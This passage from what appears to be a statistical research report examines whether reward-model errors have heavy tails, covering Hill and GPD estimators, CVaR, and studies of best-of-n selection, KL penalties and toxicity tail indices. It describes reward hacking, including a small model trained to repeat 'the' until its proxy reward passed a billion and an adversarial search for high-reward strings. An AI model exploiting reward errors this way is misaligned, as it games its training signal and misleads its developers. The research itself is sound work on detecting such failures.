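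| Distribution | True ξ | Hill estimate, top 5% | Hill estimate, top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto with a minimum of 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, with 10 added to every score | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Standard lognormal | 0 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | −1 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

When the Hill estimate uses the top 5% of values, the lognormal appears to have a heavier tail than the shifted Pareto, although only the Pareto has a positive index. The standard error can't be used to detect this mistake, because it is estimated as H/√k, where H is the Hill estimate and k is the number of exceedances. The estimate is therefore always √k standard errors above zero. With 1,000 exceedances, that is more than 30 standard errors for every dataset, even if its true index is zero.

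A Hill plot that keeps falling towards zero as k shrinks is a sign of a light tail, but the decline can be slow, as the exponential row shows. It is safer to use an estimator that can return zero or a negative number. A GPD fit can do this, and so can the moment estimator of Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan, which starts from Hill's logarithms. Let M₁ be their average, which is the Hill estimate, and M₂ the average of their squares. The moment estimate is

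M₁ + 1 − ½ / (1 − M₁²/M₂).

For the four logarithms above, M₁ is 0.91 and M₂ is 1.08, so the estimate is −0.17. The four scores are therefore compatible with both a power law and a tail that ends at a finite value, and k = 4 is far too small to distinguish them.

Adding a constant to every score also changes the Hill estimate, although it leaves the true index unchanged. If we add 100 to each of the ten scores, the four ratios become 200/120, 160/120, 140/120 and 125/120, and the estimate falls from 0.91 to 0.25. Subtracting 15 instead raises the estimate to 1.83. The effect shrinks as the threshold rises, but in the table a shift of 10 still matters among the top 0.1% of observations.

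This is a serious problem for reward models because training on comparisons fixes only the differences between rewards. Their zero point is arbitrary, so any Hill estimate computed from them is partly arbitrary too. The threshold can also be negative, in which case the logarithms are undefined. Subtracting the median reward first would give the same estimate wherever zero was set, but there is no reason to treat the median as the correct zero.

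Adding the same constant to every reward does not affect a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) fit, because the scores and the threshold shift together and the exceedances stay the same. If the constant differs between prompts, it does affect the fit, because pooled rewards mix the tail of the answers with the spread of the prompts' baselines. Subtracting each prompt's baseline before pooling, or studying one prompt at a time, avoids this mixing.

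### From the tail index to CVaR

For a GPD tail with ξ below 1, CVaR equals VaR + [σ + ξ(VaR − u)]/(1 − ξ). Suppose ξ is between 0 and 1, divide the formula by VaR and let the level approach 1. VaR grows without limit, so the terms in σ and u disappear and leave

CVaR/VaR → 1 + ξ/(1 − ξ) = 1/(1 − ξ).

As the level rises, the ratio of CVaR to VaR approaches 1.33 for a tail index of 0.25, 2 for 0.5, 4 for 0.75 and 10 for 0.9. De Haan proved that this limit holds for every distribution with a power-law tail and an index between 0 and 1, not only for an exact GPD. He also proved the converse, that if the ratio converges to a number c above 1, the tail follows a power law with an index of 1 − 1/c. For an exponential tail, CVaR exceeds VaR by the same amount at every level, so the ratio falls toward 1.

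The tail index can distinguish models that have the same CVaR. Models C and D from the start of the report have equal CVaR at the 0.95 level, but C's tail has an index of 0.5 and D's is exponential.

| Level | VaR, C | CVaR, C | Ratio, C | VaR, D | CVaR, D | Ratio, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 60 | 1.20 | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
| 0.995 | 72 | 103 | 1.44 | 73 | 83 | 1.14 |
| 0.9995 | 140 | 240 | 1.71 | 96 | 106 | 1.10 |
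| 0.99995 | 356 | 672 | 1.89 | 119 | 129 | 1.08 |

A test of 1,000 answers can estimate the first row directly, without a tail index. The last two rows concern answers too rare for such a test, and their predicted values depend almost entirely on ξ. At the 0.995 level, C has a slightly lower VaR than D, so an evaluator who compared only quantiles could choose C, whose tail is far more dangerous.

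The ratio of CVaR to VaR approaches its limit slowly, and adding a constant to the scores changes the ratio at any particular level. For reward models, it is better to report the difference between CVaR and VaR, which the constant does not affect.

CVaR is very sensitive to errors in ξ because its formula divides by 1 − ξ. Embrechts and colleagues fitted the Danish fire losses above 10 million kroner and estimated a VaR of 27.3 million and a CVaR of 58.2 million at the 0.99 level. The ratio of CVaR to VaR is 2.13, close to the limit of 1.99 for their index of 0.497. The 95% interval is 23.3 to 33.1 million for VaR, but 41.6 to 154.7 million for CVaR. The index has a standard error of 0.136, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.76, which gives a limiting ratio between 1.3 and 4.2.

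## What measurements of reward-model tails have found

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail, but this kind of failure occurs only if the reward model sometimes gives enormous scores to text that the starting model might write. They looked for such scores in two open reward models and found little sign of them. However, most measurements of this kind are of rewards rather than errors. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to give a tail index for the error itself.

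### Rewards on random and model-written text

Kwa and colleagues tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on Pythia 1.4B, and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The random texts were 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with every token in the vocabulary equally likely. The model-written texts were 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, which Llama 7B-chat generated from five random starting tokens.

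| Reward model | Text | Shape compared with a normal curve | Hill plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Close to normal | None given |
| Starling 7B | Random tokens | Heavier tail, slight right skew | About 0.20 at higher values, unstable at lower ones |
| Starling 7B | Written by Llama 7B-chat | Close to normal, left skew | No level stretch |

The scorer for the second row is Llama 7B-chat in the main text but Starling in the caption. The caption is probably right, because Llama 7B-chat is a chat model.

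The researchers also drew quantile plots against an exponential distribution. On these plots, an exponential tail gives a straight line, a lighter tail gives a curve that bends downwards, and a heavy tail gives a curve that gets steeper without limit. The plot for Llama's text bent downwards. The plot for Starling on random text had one outlier and was compatible with either a light or a heavy tail.

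Kwa and colleagues conclude that Starling's rewards are probably light-tailed for the purposes of their theorems, because the theorems concern text from the starting model and Llama 7B-chat is a more realistic starting model than a random generator. This is reasonable, although the Llama text followed five random tokens and so still differs from an answer to a user's question.

The estimate of 0.20 is weak evidence for either heavy or light tails. Hill estimates are positive even for light tails, and they depend on the zero point of the rewards, which is arbitrary. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalized Pareto distribution or check whether the estimate stayed stable across thresholds.

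The samples also give little information about very rare responses. If one response in 100,000 received an enormous reward, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85% chance of containing none. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for best-of-n sampling. If two reward models differ only in the top share δ of their scores, the average utility of the selected responses differs by at most nδ times the range of utility. A fault in the top millionth of scores therefore has little effect on average utility until n approaches a million.

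### A search for extreme rewards

Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-reward strings. They ran Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method designed for attacking language models, for 1,000 iterations on strings of 133 tokens. The method repeatedly changes the tokens in a string to raise its score.

The best string had a reward of 2.2377 from Starling and a log-probability of −1339.70 under Llama 7B-chat. That is an average chance of about 1 in 24,000 for each token, so Llama would practically never write it. The researchers considered a policy that uses this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. They report a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and a gain in average reward of 0.0257.

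The printed formulas do not produce these totals. They are 0.01 × (log 0.01 − 1339.70), which equals −13.44, and 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which equals 0.019. Changing both minus signs to plus signs gives the stated results:

- KL divergence: 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 0.01 × 1335.09 = 13.35 nats
- Gain in reward: 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257

The corrected signs make sense if Llama's average reward was −0.3329, since subtracting a negative number adds it.

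A policy could gain far more reward from the same 13.35 nats of KL divergence by keeping only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses. If rewards are roughly normal, that would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, using the string would improve the penalized reward only if β were below about 0.002, because the string's reward advantage is 2.57 and its penalty is about 1,335β.

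The search therefore found no catastrophic exploit, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. Kwa and colleagues say that better optimisation might find heavy-tailed rewards in the same models. They also suggest that OpenAI's private reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones do not, which would explain the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues found.

### From rewards to errors

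Every number above describes the proxy reward U = V + X and not the error X alone. If utility V and error X are independent, a short calculation supports Kwa and colleagues' inference from light-tailed rewards to light-tailed errors. For any constant c,

P(U > t) ≥ P(V > −c) × P(X > t + c).

If c is large enough that utility exceeds −c at least half the time, then the reward exceeds t at least half as often as the error exceeds t + c. A heavy upper tail in the error would therefore also appear in the rewards.

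If error and utility are not independent, the error can have a heavy tail that does not show in the distribution of rewards. Suppose some answers do harm whose size follows a power law, and the reward model does not detect the harm and gives them all an ordinary score of 0. An answer with a utility of −1,000 then has an error of 1,000, but its reward looks normal. Such a reward model seems plausible, although Kwa and colleagues consider it unlikely that error and utility would both be heavy-tailed while the reward is not.

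Hidden errors of this kind cannot make a KL penalty fail in the way the theorems describe, because that failure requires very high rewards. The tail of the rewards is therefore the right thing to measure for that risk. The tail of the error matters instead for judging whether a higher reward means a better answer. Training would push a model neither towards nor away from the harmful answers in the example.

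### How to estimate the error

Measuring a reward model's error requires a second, better score for the same responses. This score could come from people, an automatic check of correctness or a stronger reward model.

1. Sample many responses to each prompt from the starting model, and score each one with both the proxy and the better judge.
2. Put the two scores on one scale. Subtract each prompt's baseline from both, then estimate how much the proxy usually rises when the judge's score rises by one point. A noisy judge makes this slope too small, which leaves some real quality in the estimated error.
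3. Subtract the rescaled judge's score from the proxy reward. The remainder is the estimated error.
4. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest errors, and plot the logarithm of the share of errors above each value.
5. Ask another judge, who does not know the earlier scores, to check the responses with the largest errors.

The last step matters because mistakes by the judge can look like errors in the reward model. If the judge's score is V + N, where N is the judge's error, the difference between the two scores is X − N, not X. A judge who badly underrates a few good responses will create a long upper tail in that difference.

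Suppose the true error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge scores one response in 1,000 ten points too low. The chance of a true error above 5 is about 3 in 10 million, but the judge's mistakes produce apparent errors above 5 in about one response in 1,000. For every real error above 5, the judge's mistakes would add about 3,500 false ones, and the tail would seem far heavier than it is.

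Independent noise cannot hide a heavy error tail, for the same reason that independent utility cannot, but mistakes shared by the proxy and the judge can. If both overrate the same persuasive but nonsensical response by ten points, the difference between their scores is zero. Using a stronger reward model trained on similar data as the judge is therefore cheap but risky.

Estimating the index precisely also takes many responses. If the true index is near zero, a standard error of 0.05 requires about 400 exceedances, or 40,000 responses with both scores when the threshold is set at the top 1%. Scoring that many is practical with automated judges but very expensive with human raters.

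### An index of zero does not rule out failure

Even a perfect estimate of the tail index could be falsely reassuring, because some tails with an index of zero are heavy enough for the theorems of Kwa and colleagues to apply. The lognormal is one example. Another is the stretched exponential, in which the chance of exceeding t falls like e^(−t^θ) with θ below 1.

The table extends the earlier comparison of the KL divergence training requires. Each entry is the number of nats needed to raise the chance of an error above t to 1/t, which adds at least 1 to the average error. The stretched exponential has θ = 0.5.

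| Threshold t | Power law (ξ = 1/3) | Lognormal (ξ = 0) | Stretched exponential (ξ = 0) | Exponential (ξ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00008 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

The last three columns have the same tail index, but only the exponential column stays near 1 nat. The lognormal is almost as dangerous here as the power law. For most language models, Wang found that lognormal and stretched-exponential curves best fitted the severity of the model's own factual errors, though the severity scale ended at 4.

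Kwa and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation of best-of-n sampling with artificial errors. They gave utility twice the standard deviation of the error, so most of the variation in reward came from real quality. Utility kept rising as n grew to 65,536 when the errors were normally distributed, but with lognormal errors it rose at first and then began to decline somewhere between 100 and 1,000 samples.

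The researchers also trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared, adjusting the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than normal. Later it produced long runs of the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Training can therefore find a heavy-tailed error when small changes lead toward it, as they probably did here because each extra "the" could raise the reward. The experiment does not show that real reward models contain errors like this, and the researchers note that clipping the reward would have prevented the result.

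The slope of the log-survival plot, which shows the logarithm of the chance of exceeding each value, is a more useful diagnostic than the index. Gui and colleagues prove that this slope determines the limit of best-of-n sampling when utility is bounded and independent of the error. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, with a correct answer worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0.

- If the error is normal, the plot becomes ever steeper, and the share of correct answers among those selected approaches 100%.
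- If the error has an exponential tail with a scale of 1, the slope settles at −1, and the share levels off at e/(1 + e), or 73%.
- If the error is lognormal or follows a power law, the plot flattens towards a slope of zero, and the share eventually returns to 50%.

Utility can keep rising until n is very large. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t distribution, whose tail index is 1 divided by its degrees of freedom. At indices from 0.17 to 0.4, utility peaked and fell within 512 samples. At an index of 0.03, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it also eventually falls. A developer who selects from at most a few hundred responses might never notice a heavy tail of this kind.

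Normal tails are not always safe either. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider correct and incorrect answers whose rewards are both normal but with different means and standard deviations. If the incorrect answers have a lower mean but a larger spread, selection helps at first and then fails. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

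n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

With means one point apart, this is about 7 samples when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, and about 3,000 when they are 1 and 1.25. The tail index is zero in both cases, and the failure comes from the dependence between error and correctness.

### Best-of-Tails

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use a tail estimate to decide, for each prompt, how aggressively to select among a model's answers. They assume a maximum possible reward, which they rescale to 1, and examine the gap between each answer's reward and that maximum.

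1. Sample N answers and sort their rewards from the highest down.
2. Take the top K answers, where K is about √N. Divide the gap of the next answer by the gap of each of these, and average the logarithms of the ratios. The result is κ.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts.
4. Choose an answer at random, with weights proportional to [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α−1)), where r is the reward and λ controls the strength of selection.

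As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential and strongly favour the highest rewards. At α = 2 they are linear and favour high rewards much less. With λ = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 gets 148 times the weight of an answer with a reward of 0.5 when α is near 1. The ratio falls to 2.9 at α = 1.5 and to 1.8 at α = 2.

Hsu and colleagues call a tail "heavy" when κ is large, which means that many answers lie close to the maximum. About 10% of answers are within 0.01 of it when κ is 2, 1% when κ is 1, and practically none when κ is 0.1. The standard tail index is −κ, so every distribution in their model has a hard upper limit and is light-tailed, both by its index and by the definition in the theorems. A large κ is therefore not evidence of the rare, enormous rewards that make a KL penalty ineffective.

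The estimate also depends on the assumed maximum. If the threshold answer scores 5, an answer that scores 9 contributes log(5/1) = 1.61 when the maximum is 10, but only log(15/11) = 0.31 when the maximum is 20. Many reward models have no natural maximum, so someone has to choose one.

The researchers tested three small language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per prompt from a pool of 4,096. Under best-of-n sampling, accuracy typically rose and then fell as the number of sampled answers grew. Under the linear rule, accuracy did not fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than the linear rule without the later decline. It beat all the alternatives in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B on competition mathematics, but only matched the better of the two extremes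 in others. Results were similar on open-ended requests, where another reward model judged the answers.

These results are good evidence that a compromise between the two rules works well, but weaker evidence that the tail estimate is the reason. Hsu and colleagues compared their method with rules at the ends of the range, but not with a fixed α of 1.5 for every prompt, which would also be a compromise and would need no tail estimate. The estimate is also noisy. With 50 answers, K is about 7 and the standard error of κ is nearly 40% of its value. Hsu and colleagues list this noise as a limitation and also note that their formula for α is a heuristic.

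### The closest evidence on real errors

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on whether reward models have heavy tails but do not settle it. In their work on Rényi penalties, Zhang and colleagues say that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers had to create heavy tails artificially. When they attacked a reward model, its rewards became heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, but such a tail can still be lighter than an exponential. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) assumes a normal tail.

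*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) has the data needed to estimate reward-model error, with both proxy scores and "gold" scores, which stand in for true quality, for 8,192 responses per prompt. Its plots for four prompts show that the gold scores depart from a normal curve, especially in the tails, but they don't show the error, which is the difference between the proxy and gold scores.

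Gui and colleagues came closest to a direct test, because they compared reward scores with verified correctness. They used public data on five tasks and 13 reward models (65 combinations), with 32 responses per prompt. For each combination, they checked whether the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt were correct more often than the average response.

In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring responses were at least as good as average. The other six all involved the same set of programming problems. With a Starling 7B reward model, possibly the one that Kwa and colleagues had tested, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 16.5 percentage points less likely to give a correct one than choosing at random. A plot of rewards alone could not have shown this, because it doesn't show which programs work.

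The input format can also matter. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy did not clearly decline with any of four reward models when the input included both the question and the answer. When one of them, Tulu-3 8B, was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 samples and then fell by 6 percentage points. The decline was no longer clear when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual conversation format, so the change of format may have caused the drop.

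Gui and colleagues also tested which measurements predict when limiting the number of samples would improve accuracy on held-out data. They scored each predictor from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The correctness of the top-scoring responses scored 0.98, and the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97. The spread of the top rewards, which can be measured without knowing correctness, scored 0.36, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.59. The comparison is imprecise because only nine of the 130 test cases benefited from a limit. The result still gives reason for caution about methods such as Best-of-Tails that rely on rewards alone, although Gui and colleagues lacked the data to test that method directly.

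Their main results do not include a tail index for these reward models' errors. With 32 responses per prompt, the data reach only the top 3% of each prompt's scores, but the exploits in the theorems can depend on responses rarer than one in a million.

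## Checking a tail-index claim for false positives

A published tail index may reflect a small sample, a limit on the score or a convenient threshold more than the model's behaviour. In June 2026, Zhou proposed a series of checks for tail-index claims and applied them to the toxicity of four language models. Zhou wanted to know whether the tail index ξ can distinguish models that match in mean severity and CVaR. If it can't, an evaluator who has those two numbers has little reason to estimate ξ as well.

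### Five gates and two pass criteria

Zhou compares two models at a time and fits a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to each model's scores above a high quantile. The pair must first pass five *gates*, and failing any one ends the comparison.

1. *Equal means.* The whole 95% interval for the difference in mean severity must lie between −0.10 and 0.10.
2. *Equal CVaR.* The whole 95% interval for the difference in CVaR at level 0.9 must lie between −0.20 and 0.20.
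3. *Enough exceedances.* Each model needs at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. *Goodness of fit.* The Anderson–Darling test must not reject the GPD for either model at the 5% level.
5. *Stability.* Moving the threshold up or down by 0.02, for example from the 0.95 quantile to 0.93 or 0.97, must change each model's ξ by less than 0.05.

A pair that passes every gate counts as different in tail shape only if the 95% intervals for the two indices do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

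The limits in the first two gates apply to toxicity on the logit scale, where 0.10 is roughly the gap between probabilities of 0.003 and 0.0033.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Since an estimate of ξ from k exceedances has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, the difference between two independent models with the same k and similar tails has a standard error of

(1 + ξ)√(2/k).

To detect a true difference Δ with 80% probability at the 5% level, Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 of these standard errors. Solving for k gives

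k ≥ 2 × 2.80² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 (1 + ξ)²/Δ².

With ξ near zero and Δ = 0.10, each model needs about 1,570 exceedances. If the threshold is the 95% quantile, this requires about 31,400 prompts.

| Difference in ξ to detect | Exceedances per model | Prompts, threshold at 0.95 | Prompts, threshold at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 628,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 157,000 |
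| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 39,300 |

Heavier tails need more data. Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 3,500 exceedances when ξ is 0.5 and 5,700 when it is 0.9. The third gate's minimum of 500 is therefore lenient, since even when ξ is near zero, the smallest difference detectable with 500 exceedances is about 0.18.

The formula gives a lower bound because Zhou's pass criteria are stricter than the test it is based on. Two 95% intervals of equal width fail to overlap only when the estimates differ by at least 3.92 standard errors of a single estimate, whereas an ordinary test needs a difference of 2.77. *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions* (2026) describes two direct tests of whether two tail indices are equal. Both use the Hill estimator, which depends on where zero lies, so one of them shifts the data first.

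Zhou checked the pass criteria on artificial data from pairs of GPDs with known indices. One GPD in each pair had an index of zero and the other had an index between 0 and 0.20.

| True difference in ξ | Share of pairs that passed |
|---|---|
| 0 | At most 4% at any sample size |
| 0.05 | At most 9% at any sample size |
| 0.10 | Levels off near 46% |
| 0.15 | 79% with 1,000 exceedances, 90% with 1,500 |
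| 0.20 | 61% with 500 exceedances, 94% with 1,000 |

The rate for a true difference of 0.10 cannot rise much above half, because about half the estimates fall below the floor of 0.10 by chance. Zhou ran only 80 trials for each combination, so the rates have margins of error of up to about 11 percentage points. The simulation also doesn't test the gates, because the artificial scores followed a GPD by construction and included no scores below the threshold, which are needed to compare means.

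### A difference that vanished with more data

The four models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, all with downloadable weights. In the main study, each model completed 30,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts once, and Detoxify assigned each completion a toxicity probability. A threshold at the 95% quantile leaves about 1,500 exceedances per model.

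Before that, Zhou ran a pilot with Qwen alone and 2,000 prompts, comparing the normal model with versions that had random noise in their input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. With noise at 25% of the embeddings' typical size, ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97. This increase of 0.28 is nearly three times the floor, and the goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit.

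The pilot had 100 exceedances per version, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.25, and the apparent effect was barely larger than that. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

Zhou presents this as a result that a naive analyst would have published, but the analyst would have had to ignore the intervals. They ran from 0.24 to 1.00 and from 0.65 to 1.33, so the pair would also have failed the first pass criterion. The more useful lesson is that the goodness-of-fit test did not detect the noise, since all four versions in the pilot passed it.

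### A heavy tail on a score that cannot exceed 1

The full study at first appeared to show extremely heavy tails. The table gives the estimates on Detoxify's original scale and after a logit transform. The thresholds also differ between the columns.

| Model | ξ of probability, threshold 0.95 | Fit test, p-value | ξ of logit, threshold 0.99 (95% interval) | Fit test, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
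| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | −0.00 (−0.13 to 0.11) | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.06 (−0.23 to 0.05) | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.10 (−0.22 to −0.01) | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.18 (−0.27 to −0.09) | 0.25 |

An index of 1.21 implies an infinite CVaR, which is impossible for a score with a maximum of 1. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) states that a score with an upper limit must have an index of zero or less. It therefore forbids positive values when fitting the index to cosine similarities, which measure how alike two texts are and also cannot exceed 1. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the fit for three of Zhou's four models, but not for Qwen. The score's maximum would have ruled out all four estimates without a test.

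The positive estimates arise because most toxicity scores are tiny. In the pilot, Qwen's mean was about 0.003 and its worst tenth averaged about 0.02. A score can therefore be many times the threshold and still be far below 1. A small probability is almost equal to its odds, whose tail can follow a power law, and the fit extends that pattern past the maximum score of 1.

The estimated index changes from positive to negative when scores are closer to the ceiling. Of Mistral-Nemo's scores above the 99% quantile, 14% were higher than 0.9, and the fitted index was −1.01. Zhou argues that a cluster of scores just below a limit pushes the fit towards −1, the index of scores spread evenly up to that limit, and treats this estimate as spurious too. Although the positive estimate is clearly false, this one may be more accurate than it looks, because −1 was the true index in the earlier example of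 exponential logits.

After the logit transform, all four indices were close to zero or slightly negative, and every model passed the fit test. Two of the intervals lie entirely below zero, which might mean that the logits have an upper limit of their own. Another possible explanation, from *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026), is that normally distributed data have an index of zero but approach it so slowly that fits at any practical threshold give negative values.

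The logit is one of several reasonable choices. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) proves that there is always more than one change of scale that makes the extreme-value approximation exact. In its example, the area of a circle fits the theory better than the radius does, and predicted areas can be converted back to radii. Predicted toxicity quantiles can be converted back from logits in the same way, but the tail index applies only to the scale on which the analyst fitted it. For instance, Hsu and colleagues convert a reward r with a maximum of 1 to 1/(1 − r), which turns a negative index into a positive one of the same size.

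An analyst can also keep the original scale and accept a negative index. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) reports an index of −0.39 for a set of cosine similarities. Forcing the index to zero gave a worse fit and assigned some probability to similarities above the maximum.

### A pass at one threshold only

On the logit scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. One of the 30 combinations, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B at the 0.97 threshold, passed the first four gates and both pass criteria, with a difference of 0.139. Zhou rejected this result at the stability gate and called it *threshold-fishing*, which means trying several thresholds and reporting the most striking result.

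The choice of threshold alone can change the estimate of ξ by more than Zhou's floor. In their review, Belzile and Davison applied more than a dozen methods for choosing a GPD threshold to summer rainfall in Padua. The methods gave thresholds ranging from the 80% to the 99% quantile of the same data, and the resulting indices ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. The estimated once-in-a-century daily rainfall varied much less, from 108 to 125 millimetres. Belzile and Davison consider it unwise to focus on the index, and they doubt that a correct threshold exists, since most distributions change gradually from ordinary values to extreme ones.

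Automating the choice of threshold is one way to limit the analyst's freedom. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016) tests a series of thresholds and picks the lowest one above which the GPD fits adequately, correcting for the number of tests. Belzile and Davison object that such corrections assume independent tests, but fits at neighbouring thresholds reuse most of the same data.

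The evidence against Zhou's one passing pair is weaker than the paper suggests. Zhou states that Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 when the threshold moved from 0.97 to 0.95 or 0.99. But the published estimates are 0.008 at 0.97 and −0.004 at 0.99, a change of 0.012, so Qwen can only have failed at 0.95. The theory doesn't require the estimate to be stable below the chosen threshold. If a GPD describes the scores above 0.97, the index should stay the same at every higher threshold, but scores between 0.95 and 0.97 may follow a different distribution.

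The tolerance of 0.05 is also too tight at 0.97. The variance of the change in ξ between two thresholds is approximately the difference between the two estimates' variances. With 900 exceedances at 0.97 and 300 at 0.99, and ξ near zero, the change has a standard error of √(1/300 − 1/900) = 0.047. Even if both models' scores followed a GPD exactly, about half of all pairs would fail the gate by chance. The same tolerance is reasonable at 0.95, because the estimates compared there all use at least 900 exceedances.

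A difference of 0.139 at the 0.97 threshold is about three standard errors by the large-sample formula. That would be strong evidence if it came from a single planned comparison, but it is weaker as the only success among 30 comparisons. Testing on a new set of prompts, with the threshold fixed at 0.97 beforehand, would be a better check than the stability gate.

### A second scorer

Zhou also rescored the same completions by the average improbability of their tokens under Qwen2.5-3B. This score has no upper limit, so a ceiling could not distort the fit. At the 95% quantile, ξ ranged from −0.35 for Qwen to 0.13 for Mistral-Nemo, and the intervals for those two models were far apart. An analyst who looked only at the indices would have reported a large difference in tail shape.

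The pair also fails the checks for equal means and GPD fit. Mean scores ranged from 1.59 for Qwen to 2.13 for Mistral-Nemo, so nearly every pair failed the test of equal means. Qwen was also the judge, which probably made its own completions look more ordinary. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the GPD for every model at all three thresholds tried. Zhou attributes this to the highest scores coming from a mixture of code, boilerplate and stray markers, which no single curve describes. Changing the scale would not fix this, but limiting the scorer to one kind of text might.

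### How strong the negative verdict is

Zhou concludes that the tail index did not separate the four models beyond what the mean and CVaR already show. The final comparison uses logits and a threshold of 0.99, where five of the six pairs failed the test for equal means or the test for equal CVaR. Mistral-Nemo's mean and CVaR were more than twice those of the other models on the probability scale, and two pairs of smaller models differed too much in CVaR. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed, the same pair that had passed at 0.97. Their indices differed by 0.095, just below the floor of 0.10, and the intervals overlapped.

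This is weak evidence that the two tails have the same shape. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published intervals, runs from about −0.06 to 0.25, so the data are consistent with no difference and also with a difference more than twice the floor. Zhou acknowledges that the result means only that no effect as large as the floor appeared in the one available pair.

The threshold of 0.99 causes several of these difficulties. Zhou had planned to use 0.95 but chose 0.99 after seeing the results, because it was the only threshold at which all four models passed the fit test. It leaves about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the 500 required by the third gate. With 300, an ordinary test can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more, and the rule about overlapping intervals needs a difference of about 0.30. The smaller sample also reduces the power of the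 fit test, so the models may have passed for that reason and not because the fit was better.

The stability gate, as Zhou defines it, cannot apply at a threshold of 0.99, because there is no quantile at 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01. The paper nevertheless describes the gate as satisfied at that threshold. The threshold must be below 0.98 for the full check to have any scores left.

Zhou describes the limits on the mean and CVaR as fixed before the 30,000-prompt runs, but they are on the logit scale, which the study adopted after those runs had revealed the ceiling. The choice of limits does not seem to have decided the outcome, since halving them leaves no comparable pair and doubling them leaves three, none with a difference above 0.10.

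Zhou's results are therefore stronger evidence for the checks than for the absence of a difference. The ceiling is a definite error that anyone using a toxicity classifier could repeat, and the pilot shows how large the noise can be. But no real difference between language models has ever passed the full procedure, so we don't know whether it can detect one.

The study also did not test any reward models. Rewards usually have no fixed maximum, so the ceiling problem may not arise, but small samples and selective thresholds could mislead in the same way. To check whether a reward model's top choices are correct, Gui and colleagues use a measure that depends only on the rank of each response. Order-preserving changes of scale therefore don't affect it, but it requires knowing which responses are correct.

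### The same checks on a positive claim

*ERRORQUAKE*, Wang's study of factual errors, reaches the opposite conclusion from Zhou's. It reports that 85 of 210 pairs of models have clearly different tail slopes although their error rates differ by less than five percentage points. That count is based on human ratings, and it falls to 31 with scores from language-model judges. Equal error rates are a weaker condition than Zhou's, because models that err equally often can still differ in mean severity and CVaR.

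The thresholds are a bigger problem because Wang chose a separate one for each model. In the full results, the slope for DeepSeek-V3.2 is fitted to all errors scored 0.5 or more, while the slope for Ministral-14B is fitted only to those scored 2.5 or more. These two models are the study's main example of equal error rates with different tails. When Wang fitted Ministral-14B with the 0.5 threshold too, its slope was 0.53, close to the 0.60 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The counts of severe errors do not support a heavier tail for DeepSeek-V3.2 either.

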